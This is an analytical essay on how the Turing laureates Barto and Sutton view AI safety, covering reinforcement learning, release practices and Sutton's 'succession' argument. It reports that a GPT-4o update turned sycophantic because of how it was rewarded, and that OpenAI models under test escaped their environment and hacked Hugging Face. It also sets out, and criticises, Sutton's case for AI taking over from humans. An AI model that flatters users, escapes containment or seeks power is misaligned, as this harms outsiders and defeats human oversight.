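# What Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton said about AI safety when they won the Turing Award

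## The award, the two laureates and the interviews they gave

Computer scientists Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed modern reinforcement learning from the late 1970s on. This method trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good results instead of examples of the right answer. On 5 March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing researchers and professionals, named them winners of the A.M. Turing Award, which people in the field often call the Nobel Prize of computing. In interviews that week, Barto complained that AI companies release software to millions of people without safeguards (tests, limits and monitoring meant to prevent harm), and Sutton called fears about AI overblown. Some headline writers presented Barto's complaint as a warning from both men.

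ACM (2025) announced Barto and Sutton's award in March 2025 as the 2024 Turing Award, but the year is sometimes confused. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that had funded much of Barto's research, gives the year as 2024 in the title of *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* but refers to the "2025" award in the final paragraph. The 2025 award went to Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard for quantum information science (Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation, *Congratulations to 2025 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients*).

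Barto and Sutton share the $1 million prize, which Google funds. Google also makes chatbots, the kind of product Barto criticized. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, praised the laureates in ACM's announcement for tools that "remain a central pillar of the AI boom". According to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, Sutton thought he would probably give his half to the Openmind Research Institute, a non-profit he co-founded to give young scientists time for basic questions, and Barto hoped to fund graduate fellowships at his old university.

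### Learning from reward

Most machine learning works from examples. A supervised learning system is given an input together with the correct response, and adjusts itself to shrink the gap between that response and its own. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct response. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time.

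In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, Barto compares this to a filmmaker who learns only what percentage of critics liked each film. The percentage doesn't show what would have made the film better, so the filmmaker can only make different films and see how they score. For this reason, Barto thinks "trial-and-evaluation" is a better name than "trial-and-error".

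*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) gives a small early example of how a machine can do this. A program pushed a simulated cart left or right to balance a pole hinged to the cart. It wasn't told how to push, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a certain angle or the cart hit the end of its track. By then the program had made many pushes, and the signal didn't identify the bad ones.

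They solved this by splitting the program in two. One part chooses the pushes, and the other, the critic, learns to predict future failure. Its predictions stand in for the missing feedback. Suppose a failure counts as −1 and everything else as 0. The pole leans a little to the right, and the critic rates this position at −0.2, based on past attempts. The program pushes the cart left, the pole tips further, and the critic rates the new position at −0.6. The pole hasn't fallen yet, but the rating has dropped by 0.4, and the program treats that drop as a penalty for the push. It is then less likely to push left the next time the pole leans that way. The critic also lowers its rating of the earlier position, because that position led to a worse one than predicted.

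In symbols, the learning signal after each step is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, V(s) the critic's prediction before the step, V(s′) its prediction after it, and γ a number at or just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for slightly less. (With r = 0 and γ = 1, the bad push gives −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4.) This is temporal difference learning, which Sutton worked out in his 1984 dissertation and which ACM singled out as the pair's foremost contribution. It carries over directly to chess, where the true reward comes only at the end of the game. If a move raises the program's predicted chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, the program counts the extra ten points as a reward there and then.

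A program must also sometimes try actions other than the one it currently rates highest, or it will never find out whether another is better. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and Barto later made it central to his case for public research funding.

The method received little attention for decades, then became prominent in the 2010s, when researchers combined it with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. Developers later applied the method to chatbots. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to produce text from large amounts of human writing. In a second phase, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, developers turn those judgments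 into a reward, and the model learns to give answers that score well. Developers have since had language models attempt problems repeatedly and learn from the results. *Radical Reads*, a newsletter from the investor Radical Ventures, explained the "reasoning" models o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in this way.

Sutton has mixed feelings about this success. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a question-and-answer piece with both laureates in Communications of the ACM, he agreed that language models use the tools he and Barto made, including in the processes "mistakenly called 'reasoning'". But he said the models learn from human data, mimic people and have no goals of their own, whereas he wants systems that learn from their own experience. So the products Barto complained about contain the laureates' method, but neither man regards a chatbot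 as what he set out to build.

### Two careers

Barto earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Michigan in 1975 and came to the University of Massachusetts Amherst two years later as a postdoctoral researcher. Sutton was then studying psychology at Stanford and reading whatever the library had on learning machines. Most of it disappointed him because it dealt with recognizing patterns, whereas he knew that animals act to get rewards. The exception was the work of A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist who believed that neurons are hedonists, each acting to maximize something like pleasure. Sutton wrote to Klopf and met him, and in 1978 he joined the Air Force-funded project at Amherst that was testing the idea. He became Barto's first doctoral student. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, came out in 1998 and had more than 75,000 citations by the time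 of the award.

Barto stayed at UMass Amherst and retired in 2012, according to the university. He told *Communications of the ACM* that he was "happily retired", read what he liked and followed his former students' projects only loosely. He was 76 when he won the award.

Sutton, nine years younger, was still hard at work. He had spent nine years at the research laboratory of the telephone company GTE and four at AT&T's before he moved to the University of Alberta in 2003. From 2017 to 2023 he also worked for DeepMind, whose Edmonton laboratory he led until Google's parent company closed it. (His university has given him a larger part in DeepMind's best-known success than the dates allow. MacPherson (2025), in *AI's architect*, has him developing AlphaGo alongside his former doctoral student David Silver, but the program won its first famous match the year before Sutton joined.)

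In March 2025 Sutton was a professor at Alberta, chief scientific advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) and a research scientist at Keen Technologies. Keen, a Dallas company led by the programmer John Carmack, works towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Sutton has since left Keen to start his own laboratory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. In July 2026 he told reporters in Shanghai that he sees the new venture, a for-profit company called Oak Lab, as a complement to Openmind, in an interview that 金 (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. Sutton therefore had, and still has, a professional stake in advanced AI going ahead, while Barto was retired and could criticize the industry without hurting his own interests.

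### Who spoke to whom

The week's coverage came out of several separate conversations, and it matters which remark belongs to which. ACM's award page lists 21 articles and announcements. Five bear on what the laureates said about AI and its risks, or come up often in that connection:

- The Financial Times ran *Turing Award winners warn over unsafe deployment of AI models*, the origin of Barto's complaint about safeguards. Its main subject was the haste and the commercial motives of AI companies. Most people met it second-hand, through Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025), a one-screen summary on a technology forum, or through the fuller *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, from the German site heise online. Both quote the men individually, and neither makes clear whether they spoke to the newspaper together.
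- The Associated Press interviewed them jointly. Its story, which the Daily Hampshire Gazette printed for readers near Amherst, is mostly about the history of "hedonistic" machines, but it also records that the two disagreed in front of the reporter about risk.
- Axios had a joint interview as well. Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* dwells on the years when their subject was out of fashion, with a short passage on AI's dangers at the end.
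- The Canadian technology site BetaKit spoke to Sutton alone, and at most length about safety and the path to human-like AI. The title gives the flavour: BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*.
- WIRED covered the award under the title *Pioneers of Reinforcement Learning Win the Turing Award*.

The headlines in the Financial Times and BetaKit gave opposite impressions of what the year's laureates thought.

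### The complaint they shared

According to the reports, Barto and Sutton both criticized President Trump's plans to cut federal research spending. In Slashdot's summary of the Financial Times interview, Barto called the cuts "wrong and a tragedy" because they would take away the chance to do exploratory work like his and Sutton's. heise online reports that both men also feared devastating consequences for America's scientific lead. Neither report quotes Sutton on the subject.

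American science was going through a difficult few months at the time. Hazenbush, in *Leading Computing Organizations Urge Congress to Protect U.S. Research Investments*, described funding freezes, proposed budget cuts and layoffs at federal science agencies, including the NSF. *Communications of the ACM* had been planning a special issue for the NSF's 75th anniversary, and the editors wrote in their introduction, *Keeping the Dream Alive*, that the layoffs and cuts gave it a new purpose. They asked scientists for personal accounts of publicly funded work that had paid off. Barto's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in late 2025, is one of these accounts, though it doesn't mention the cuts.

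Barto bases the article on the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. He first heard of it as a graduate student at Michigan from John Holland, who devised optimization methods modelled on evolution. A population that only exploits, breeding from whatever is fittest now, gets stuck when the environment changes. Mutation has drawbacks but can lead to better designs. Barto applies this to research budgets. Applied research exploits what scientists already know, basic research explores, and a sensible funder pays for a mix of the two.

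Barto uses his own career as evidence. The Air Force funding that began in 1977 required only annual reports and a final report, and the later NSF grants he describes also required reports, but no devices or patents. Klopf's theory was far outside the mainstream of both neuroscience and AI, and parts of it did not survive scrutiny. But it led Barto and Sutton to realize that a system maximizing reward differs from one correcting errors, and they had about five years, with almost no other duties, to explore that difference. Few researchers cited the resulting papers at first, and citations rose steeply only much later. Barto includes a graph of the citations to show how long a good idea may take to gain recognition.

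This offers some support for the case against the cuts, but one success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence. Someone who favoured the cuts could ask how many other open-ended grants from 1977 led nowhere. Barto's framework partly answers this, since exploration can be worthwhile even when most attempts fail, but it doesn't specify how much exploration is enough. The simple learning rule he describes explores only occasionally, and the analogy doesn't determine the right share for a national budget. The analogy is a strong argument against abolishing basic research, but a less clear one against trimming it.

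Barto told Axios that at times he could not get funding because his topic was unfashionable and he refused to switch. A generous budget would not have helped him much if the people handing it out had all wanted expert systems, the rule-based programs that dominated AI when he began. The first project went ahead because one Air Force scientist had an odd theory and the means to get it tested.

The article touches on AI safety only in half a sentence near the end. Barto says there that researchers are still developing, among other things, methods to reduce the risks of exploring by trial and error "online", that is, while a system is in operation.

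The worst of the cuts to the NSF's research budget did not happen the following year. On 28 January 2026, seven computing organizations, including ACM, thanked the leaders of the congressional appropriations committees for a bill that kept the agency's research funding near its 2025 level. In their letter, they also regretted that funding for traineeships and computing education had fallen. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, also signed the letter.

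## Barto's charge that companies release AI without safeguards

Barto told the Financial Times that it was "not good engineering practice" to release software to millions of people without safeguards. He added that engineering practice "has evolved to try to mitigate the negative consequences of technology", and that he did not see AI companies doing this. Weatherbed quotes both sentences in *Latest Turing Award winners again warn of AI dangers*, a report for The Verge. She also includes the comparison that became the best-known part of the interview, that the companies' approach is like "building a bridge and testing it by having people use it".

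Barto also objected to the companies' motives. In Weatherbed's account, he said the companies were "motivated by business incentives" when they should be advancing research. In TechSpot's longer version, he said the idea of building huge data centers and charging people to use the software was driving things, and "that is not the motive that I would subscribe to".

### Who said what

The remarks about safeguards are Barto's, and Weatherbed, TechSpot, Slashdot and heise online all credit them to him alone. Confusion about who made them comes from headlines and opening lines. Techmeme's one-sentence summary of the newspaper's article, *Turing winners Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton warn over unsafe AI deployment*, attributes Barto's words about engineering practice to both men.

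It is less clear who made the bridge comparison. Slashdot and heise online credit it to Barto, while Weatherbed and TechSpot credit it to both men. It is probably Barto's, since it illustrates his sentence about engineering practice, and Slashdot and heise online both attach it to that sentence. But the second-hand reports aren't reliable about who said what. TechSpot has Barto saying that developers need to understand the human mind better before they build systems with human-level intelligence, while heise online credits a similar remark to Sutton, so at least one of them probably mixed up the speakers.

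It is unclear how much of Barto's charge Sutton shared. Heise online reported that both men criticized the pace of development and the lack of testing, but none of these reports quotes Sutton on safeguards or testing. His quoted remarks are about other things, such as the talk of AGI, which he called hype. That same week, he told BetaKit that concerns about AI were overblown.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, took Barto's charge as a joint statement. In an X post congratulating the two winners, he said he stood with them and that it was irresponsible to release models to the public without the right technical and societal safeguards. This was stronger than Barto's criticism of poor engineering, because Bengio made a moral judgment and wanted protections in society as well as in the product.

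### The argument and the bridge

Barto's remarks amount to a short argument:

1. Engineers in established fields have learned to reduce the harm a product can do before the public uses it.
2. AI companies release products to millions of people without doing this.
3. They do so for commercial reasons.
4. Their way of releasing products is therefore bad engineering.

In the published remarks, Barto didn't name a company or product, propose a specific test or rule, or define "safeguards". Tests, limits and monitoring protect people only if they can change what happens. For example, a test is a safeguard if a bad result can stop the release, and monitoring is one if someone is ready to withdraw the product.

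The claim about engineering is broadly true, though engineers learned much of their caution from public failures. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940, and wind tore it apart four months later. Wind-tunnel tests then became a normal part of designing long suspension bridges.

Even careful engineers sometimes find a fault only when people start using the product. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, the crowds made it sway sideways. Walkers adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. The design codes of the time didn't cover this effect, and few engineers knew about it. The bridge closed after two days and stayed shut until 2002 while engineers fitted dampers. In a sense, people did test this bridge by using it, but its engineers had checked for the faults they knew about, and the operators shut it once a new one appeared.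 It is fairer to expect the same of AI companies than to expect perfection.

A bridge also has a more complete specification than a general-purpose model. An engineer can state the loads and winds a bridge must withstand, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot to do. So a company can't show that a chatbot is safe the way an engineer can show that a bridge will carry a given load. The company can still test for known faults and release the product in stages.

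Software is also easier to withdraw than a bridge, so it's more reasonable to find some faults after release, as long as the harm can be reversed. A company can restore an earlier version of a chatbot, but it can't undo what a user did on the chatbot's advice. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, also can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

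### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's release of a new version of GPT-4o, seven weeks after Barto's interview, is a good test of his argument. The company rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

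OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened and lists the checks the company ran before releasing a model. Automated evaluations measured abilities and behaviour, and in-house experts talked to the model. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models and risky new products, OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to make the system misbehave. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those to the old one.

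So Barto's claim is false of OpenAI if he meant that it had no safeguards at all. OpenAI had been testing its models for safety since at least March 2023, when it published an account of that testing alongside GPT-4. More charitably, he may have meant that the companies' safeguards were too weak for products with so many users, and the GPT-4o case supports that claim.

The fault came partly from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Barto has warned about this kind of problem. In *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, an interview for IBM, he told Brodsky that designers must specify rewards carefully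 or the system may do something unexpected and harmful.

OpenAI's evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good results. It launched the model, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

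OpenAI's quick withdrawal counts in its favour, as closing the Millennium Bridge does for the bridge's operators. But OpenAI had more warning than they did. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Yet OpenAI had no test to check whether the model met that specification.

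The A/B test shows a further weakness in testing a product by having people use it. Many people enjoy flattery, so this fault can raise a product's ratings, whereas people notice and dislike a bridge that sways. Testing the model on more users in the same way might only have made OpenAI more confident.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even without firm measurements, and to add sycophancy tests. It also said that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. This is true in general but a poor excuse for missing a fault the company had already discussed. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, an essay by someone whose team had built tests for AI misbehaviour, agrees that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy. The writer also asks what such tests would have shown, and whether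 preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than today's companies can manage. If prevention is that hard, better testing alone won't satisfy Barto.

### Whose fault is a false answer?

Sutton made a point to BetaKit that counts against Barto's argument, although he wasn't replying to it. He agreed that there is something to fear when people believe what ChatGPT tells them, since language models make errors and invent facts. But he said "it's a problem with people being gullible," not really with the technology.

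Yannis Ioannidis, the president of ACM, made a joke similar to Sutton's at a meeting that Communications of the ACM covered, saying that researchers worry less about very advanced artificial intelligence than about "very low human intelligence". The joke has some truth to it, because a lawyer who files a brief without checking whether the cases in it exist has failed at the job, whatever software produced the draft. Teaching people to check answers would prevent some harm that testing models could not.

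Still, the objection doesn't weaken Barto's case much. Engineers design for the people who will use a product, including the careless ones, which is why bridges have railings. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people knows that some of them will believe its mistakes. Speakers at the same meeting mentioned teenagers whom chatbots had encouraged to kill themselves, and "gullible" poorly describes what went wrong in those cases.

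The GPT-4o update further weakens the objection, because the product's behaviour affected how people judged its answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human raters to make their answers look better than they are. If a company's training method rewards a model for winning people over, the company can't put all the blame on its users.

### Anthropic's restricted model

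A year after the interview, another company did roughly what Barto had asked for. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

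Anthropic gave access to large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before a wide release, and that it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

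A model that could find flaws nobody had published could also give people information that wasn't on the open internet. In March 2025, a commenter under Slashdot's summary had written that safeguards on language models are pointless because people can learn the same things online. That claim was already debatable then, and it was plainly wrong about such a model.

Anthropic's decision shows that an AI company can hold back a product it could sell, but one company's decision about one model, made 13 months after Barto spoke, doesn't show that he was wrong about the industry in 2025. Anthropic's own rules for managing dangerous AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, also didn't require the decision. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its long report on the model's abilities and risks, states that the decision did not stem from that policy.

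The restriction was also short. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was extending access to about 150 more organizations. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. In nine weeks, the company had gone from considering existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model of this class publicly. That could mean fast progress on safeguards or pressure to sell, and the dates alone don't show which. In either case, Anthropic widened access in stages and gave software makers time to repair flaws first, which is much closer to ordinary engineering practice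 than a launch to everyone at once.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Barto complained about the release of software, but AI systems can now cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they escaped the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026) and *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported the break-in on 22 July. A month later, OpenAI published its findings and the steps it was taking on security, monitoring and alignment in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

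The bridge comparison doesn't fit this case well. A bridge that fails a load test collapses in place, and engineers can clear the area beforehand. OpenAI was running the kind of test a careful company should run, and the test itself harmed an outsider, Hugging Face. A rule that only required testing before release would not have prevented that.

Barto's more general point does apply. If engineering practice exists to reduce the negative consequences of technology, it has to cover laboratory work as well as released products. Chemical engineers and virologists have long followed containment rules in their work. Anthropic took a small step in this direction with Mythos Preview. Before it let staff use an early version widely in February 2026, it set aside 24 hours, which is not long, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never done this before.

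### The commercial motive and the new state laws

Barto offered no evidence in the published remarks that commercial motives explain the companies' behaviour, but the idea is plausible because AI companies spend enormous sums on data centers and need paying customers. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway, according to PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). His account supports the charge that companies know about the dangers, but money isn't the only possible reason for going ahead. Some developers believe that the benefits justify the haste, or that a less careful rival will get there first if they stop. Another Slashdot commenter compared the competition between nations to the race for the atomic bomb.

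Barto's conclusion doesn't depend on the companies' motive. An untested bridge is badly engineered even if a charity built it. Commercial interest can also favour caution, since a company that sells to banks and hospitals has reason to avoid scandals. The motive matters more in choosing a remedy. If companies neglect safeguards because doing so is profitable, appeals to good practice will fail whenever caution becomes expensive, and someone outside the companies will have to set rules.

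Two American states have begun to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, by the payments news site The Paypers (2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

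These laws address part of Barto's complaint. California requires a company to publish its safeguards and can fine it for not following its own framework. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, which Barto's sentence about releasing software left out. But the company still chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing, and it doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model. Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could release another flattering chatbot to hundreds of millions of people without coming near that threshold.

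## How far Barto and Sutton disagree about the danger of advanced AI

Axios and the Associated Press (AP) each interviewed Barto and Sutton jointly, but their reports seem to conflict on how dangerous the two men think AI is. Axios reported that both thought current fears about AI were overblown, though they said highly intelligent systems could cause significant upheaval while society adjusts. In the AP story in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, Sutton dismissed concerns about a threat to humanity as overblown, but Barto disagreed, saying, "You have to be cognizant of potential unexpected consequences."

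Barto's quotes are similar in both stories. He told Axios that AI could improve many aspects of life "assuming sufficient caution is taken". "Overblown" is the reporter's summary of his view, and neither story quotes him using the word. He probably meant that people exaggerate the danger but should still take precautions. The AP also reported the disagreement in connection with AI agents that constantly try to improve themselves, which a cautious person could find more worrying than the chatbots of 2025.

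Sutton is calmer than Barto but expects a more dramatic future. He thinks machines will surpass humans and take over, and that we should be glad about it. Many other people who play down the dangers of AI doubt that machines will ever become very capable.

### Barto on rewards that go wrong

Errors made during trial-and-error learning hardly matter in a simulation. Barto told Brodsky that a real robot may fall and damage itself, and that it also learns much more slowly because simulations run far faster than physical experience.

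A badly chosen reward, the danger Barto warned of, can produce a system that scores well while doing the wrong thing. This failure is harder to see than a robot that keeps falling over. Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for each cup it delivers and loses 2 for each cup it breaks. If it works carefully, it delivers 8 cups an hour and breaks none, for 80 points. If it rushes, it delivers 12 and breaks 3, for 114 points. The robot will learn to rush, even if its owner would rather keep the cups. A penalty of 14 points per broken cup would make careful work score higher, but the designer has to anticipate broken cups, as well as other problems such as spilled coffee or an injured cat.

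Barto is interested in giving a system several reward signals instead of one. He notes that different parts of the brain probably receive different signals, and that human rewards come from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years. Separate scores for deliveries and breakages would make the robot's trade-off easier to see. But someone would still have to decide how many deliveries a broken cup is worth, and extra rewards can do harm, as the one based on users' ratings did in GPT-4o.

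Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend and value. Barto called it "a non-trivial problem" and said he had no prescription for it. He hoped that reinforcement learning could lead AI to adopt the values of the people using it. That would help most users, but it would be bad if the user wanted to break into a hospital's computers.

He also doubts that researchers should aim for AI that matches people in every ability. "I don't see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal," he told Brodsky, adding that trying to understand human intelligence is a different goal. He would rather see robots that help people with disabilities, or systems that improve long courses of medical treatment. According to the AP, he describes himself as a Luddite, though he wants better robots. Barto didn't make the connection himself, but narrow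 systems like these also suit his caution about rewards, since it's easier to say what a good result is for one treatment than for everything a person might do.

### Sutton on the people who are afraid

Sutton told BetaKit that "the doomers are out of line", meaning people who expect AI to bring catastrophe. He dislikes even the term "AI safety". His greatest fear was that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he was disappointed in fellow researchers for helping people demonize the field. He went further six months later in a speech in Shanghai, saying that fear of AI was "stoked by certain organizations and people that benefit from it", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

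None of this shows that AI is safe. People may blame AI unfairly for unemployment and still be right about other dangers. The argument about who benefits also applies to Sutton, who has a company to finance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview about Oak Lab, he mentioned having talked to his hosts that day about investing. Having something to gain doesn't make either Sutton or the people he accuses wrong.

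Sutton is wary of military AI. He told BetaKit that he wouldn't work on it and that "we shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI". In March 2026 he told the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning*, that fear was unnecessary and a bad way to deal with change, but might be needed to make the public pay attention. That is a little softer than "out of line", though he still thought the fear was mistaken.

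Barto and Sutton gave another joint interview in January 2026, in the ACM ByteCast episode *Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton* (2026). ACM's description of the episode covers their collaboration, the links between their work and neuroscience, and the relationship between people and AI. It does not indicate that either man had changed his mind about the risks.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

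In March 2025, Sutton told BetaKit there was a one-in-four chance that someone would create human-like AI by 2030, and an even chance by 2040. So his calm about the danger can't come from thinking that human-like AI is far away.

Sutton doubts that language models will lead to AGI, and he has called the companies' talk of it hype. In *Edmonton AI pioneer Richard Sutton wins Turing Award* (Snyder, 2025), he complained that ChatGPT doesn't change its weights in response to experience. He said it isn't surprised by anything that happens because it has no expectation about what will happen.

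In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether language models already learn through prediction and surprise, since they predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and adjust when they are wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, whereas an intelligent agent must predict what the world will do in response. He also said that predicting tokens isn't a real goal, because it doesn't change the world. Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that they are "in some way given that goal to find the proof", but said that mathematics is closer to computation, while an agent has to learn from experience how the physical world works.

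This concession matters for safety because developers now train language models with rewards on many kinds of task. Barto's concern about badly chosen rewards therefore applies to these models, even if Sutton would not say they have learned goals. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did real damage, whether or not they had goals in his sense.

Results since then count against some of Sutton's doubts. In March 2025, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that by November 2026, some models could complete half of the tasks that take up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set. Sutton could reply that software, like mathematics, is closer to computation than to the physical world. But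 OpenAI reported the same month that proteins designed with help from its GPT-6 models and specialized biology models showed signs of binding to their targets in physical laboratory tests.

Sutton's complaint that models don't learn while in use has held up better. A model can use what someone tells it in a conversation, but its weights usually stay fixed. In the Sequoia interview, he called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and said fluent language makes up 20 to 25 per cent of intelligence. He didn't explain how he measured this.

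Sutton wants AI that never stops learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns something new overwrites what it knew before. He believes two changes would largely fix this. Each weight would have its own learning speed, so that most of the network barely changes when a new example arrives, and the system would keep adding new units with random weights, so that it doesn't lose the ability to learn. This is part of his plan for Oak, an architecture he thinks could lead to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, Oak starts with no knowledge of any particular world and assumes that every goal comes down to maximizing a single reward.

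Such a system would be harder to make safe than today's chatbots because it would keep changing after its pre-release tests. It would also depend heavily on a single reward, whereas Barto is interested in using several. Sutton does not discuss the danger of badly chosen rewards in the remarks quoted here, but the 2018 edition of his textbook with Barto ends with a chapter that covers the future societal impacts of reinforcement learning, according to the description in 49th Shelf's *Computers Intelligence (ai) & Semantics*. He did tell Patel about a related danger: an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn, then absorbs what they bring back, might take in viruses or "hidden goals" that change or destroy it. He was worried about the AI's safety, but an AI that picks up hidden goals is a problem for people too.

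### Why Sutton welcomes succession

Succession is Sutton's word for a future in which AI systems take over from humans as the most capable and powerful beings. He made the case for it in the Shanghai speech with four predictions:

1. There will be no global consensus.
2. People will eventually create true intelligence.
3. It will surpass current human intelligence.
4. Power will flow to the most intelligent agents.

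Sutton concluded that we should embrace the succession to AI "with courage, pride and a sense of adventure". He gave Patel the same four-part argument that month, but acknowledged that the successors might be AI-augmented humans.

The lack of global consensus will make it hard to stop AI development everywhere. But governments can agree on one danger without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. AI is worth much more money than those chemicals were, which would make a treaty to limit it harder to get but not impossible.

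Sutton's prediction that true intelligence will be created is a safe one, partly because he sets no date for it. It is also plausible that AI will surpass us. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from human games, and there is no obvious reason why human ability should be the limit in other fields. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most of life.

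The claim about power is the weakest. It fits the relationship between humans and other apes but fits human societies badly. The cleverest people in a country seldom govern it, and the physicists who built the atomic bomb didn't get to decide how to use it. Sutton's own forecast to Mitchell also makes the flow of power look less natural. He expects people to keep AIs subservient at first, in "something like discrimination", and eventually to decide that machines are minds like ours and accept them. If power depends on that decision, people could decide not to accept them.

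Sutton told Patel that the four predictions "seem clear and sure to happen". Even if each had a 90 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be only about 66 per cent, which is still high enough to take succession seriously.

But the predictions alone give no reason to welcome succession. People on a floodplain may be certain that a flood is coming and still build walls against it. Sutton said that succession could turn out well or badly, which is a good reason to work on making it turn out well. Much of the work in the field whose name he dislikes aims to do that.

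Sutton's enthusiasm comes from his values. He sees the creation of AI as a triumph in humanity's long effort to understand itself, and as one of the four great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He told Patel that plants, animals and people replicate without understanding how they work, while designers will understand the minds they build and be able to improve them. He also thinks the world is now in a "pretty bad" state, and that more intelligence will make it better. People are "amazing, wonderful machines", he told the AP, but not the "end product".

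Someone who shares these values may well welcome succession. But the claim about design faces a problem in Sutton's own field, reinforcement learning. These systems learn their own behaviour, so a designer can understand the learning method perfectly without knowing what the trained system will do.

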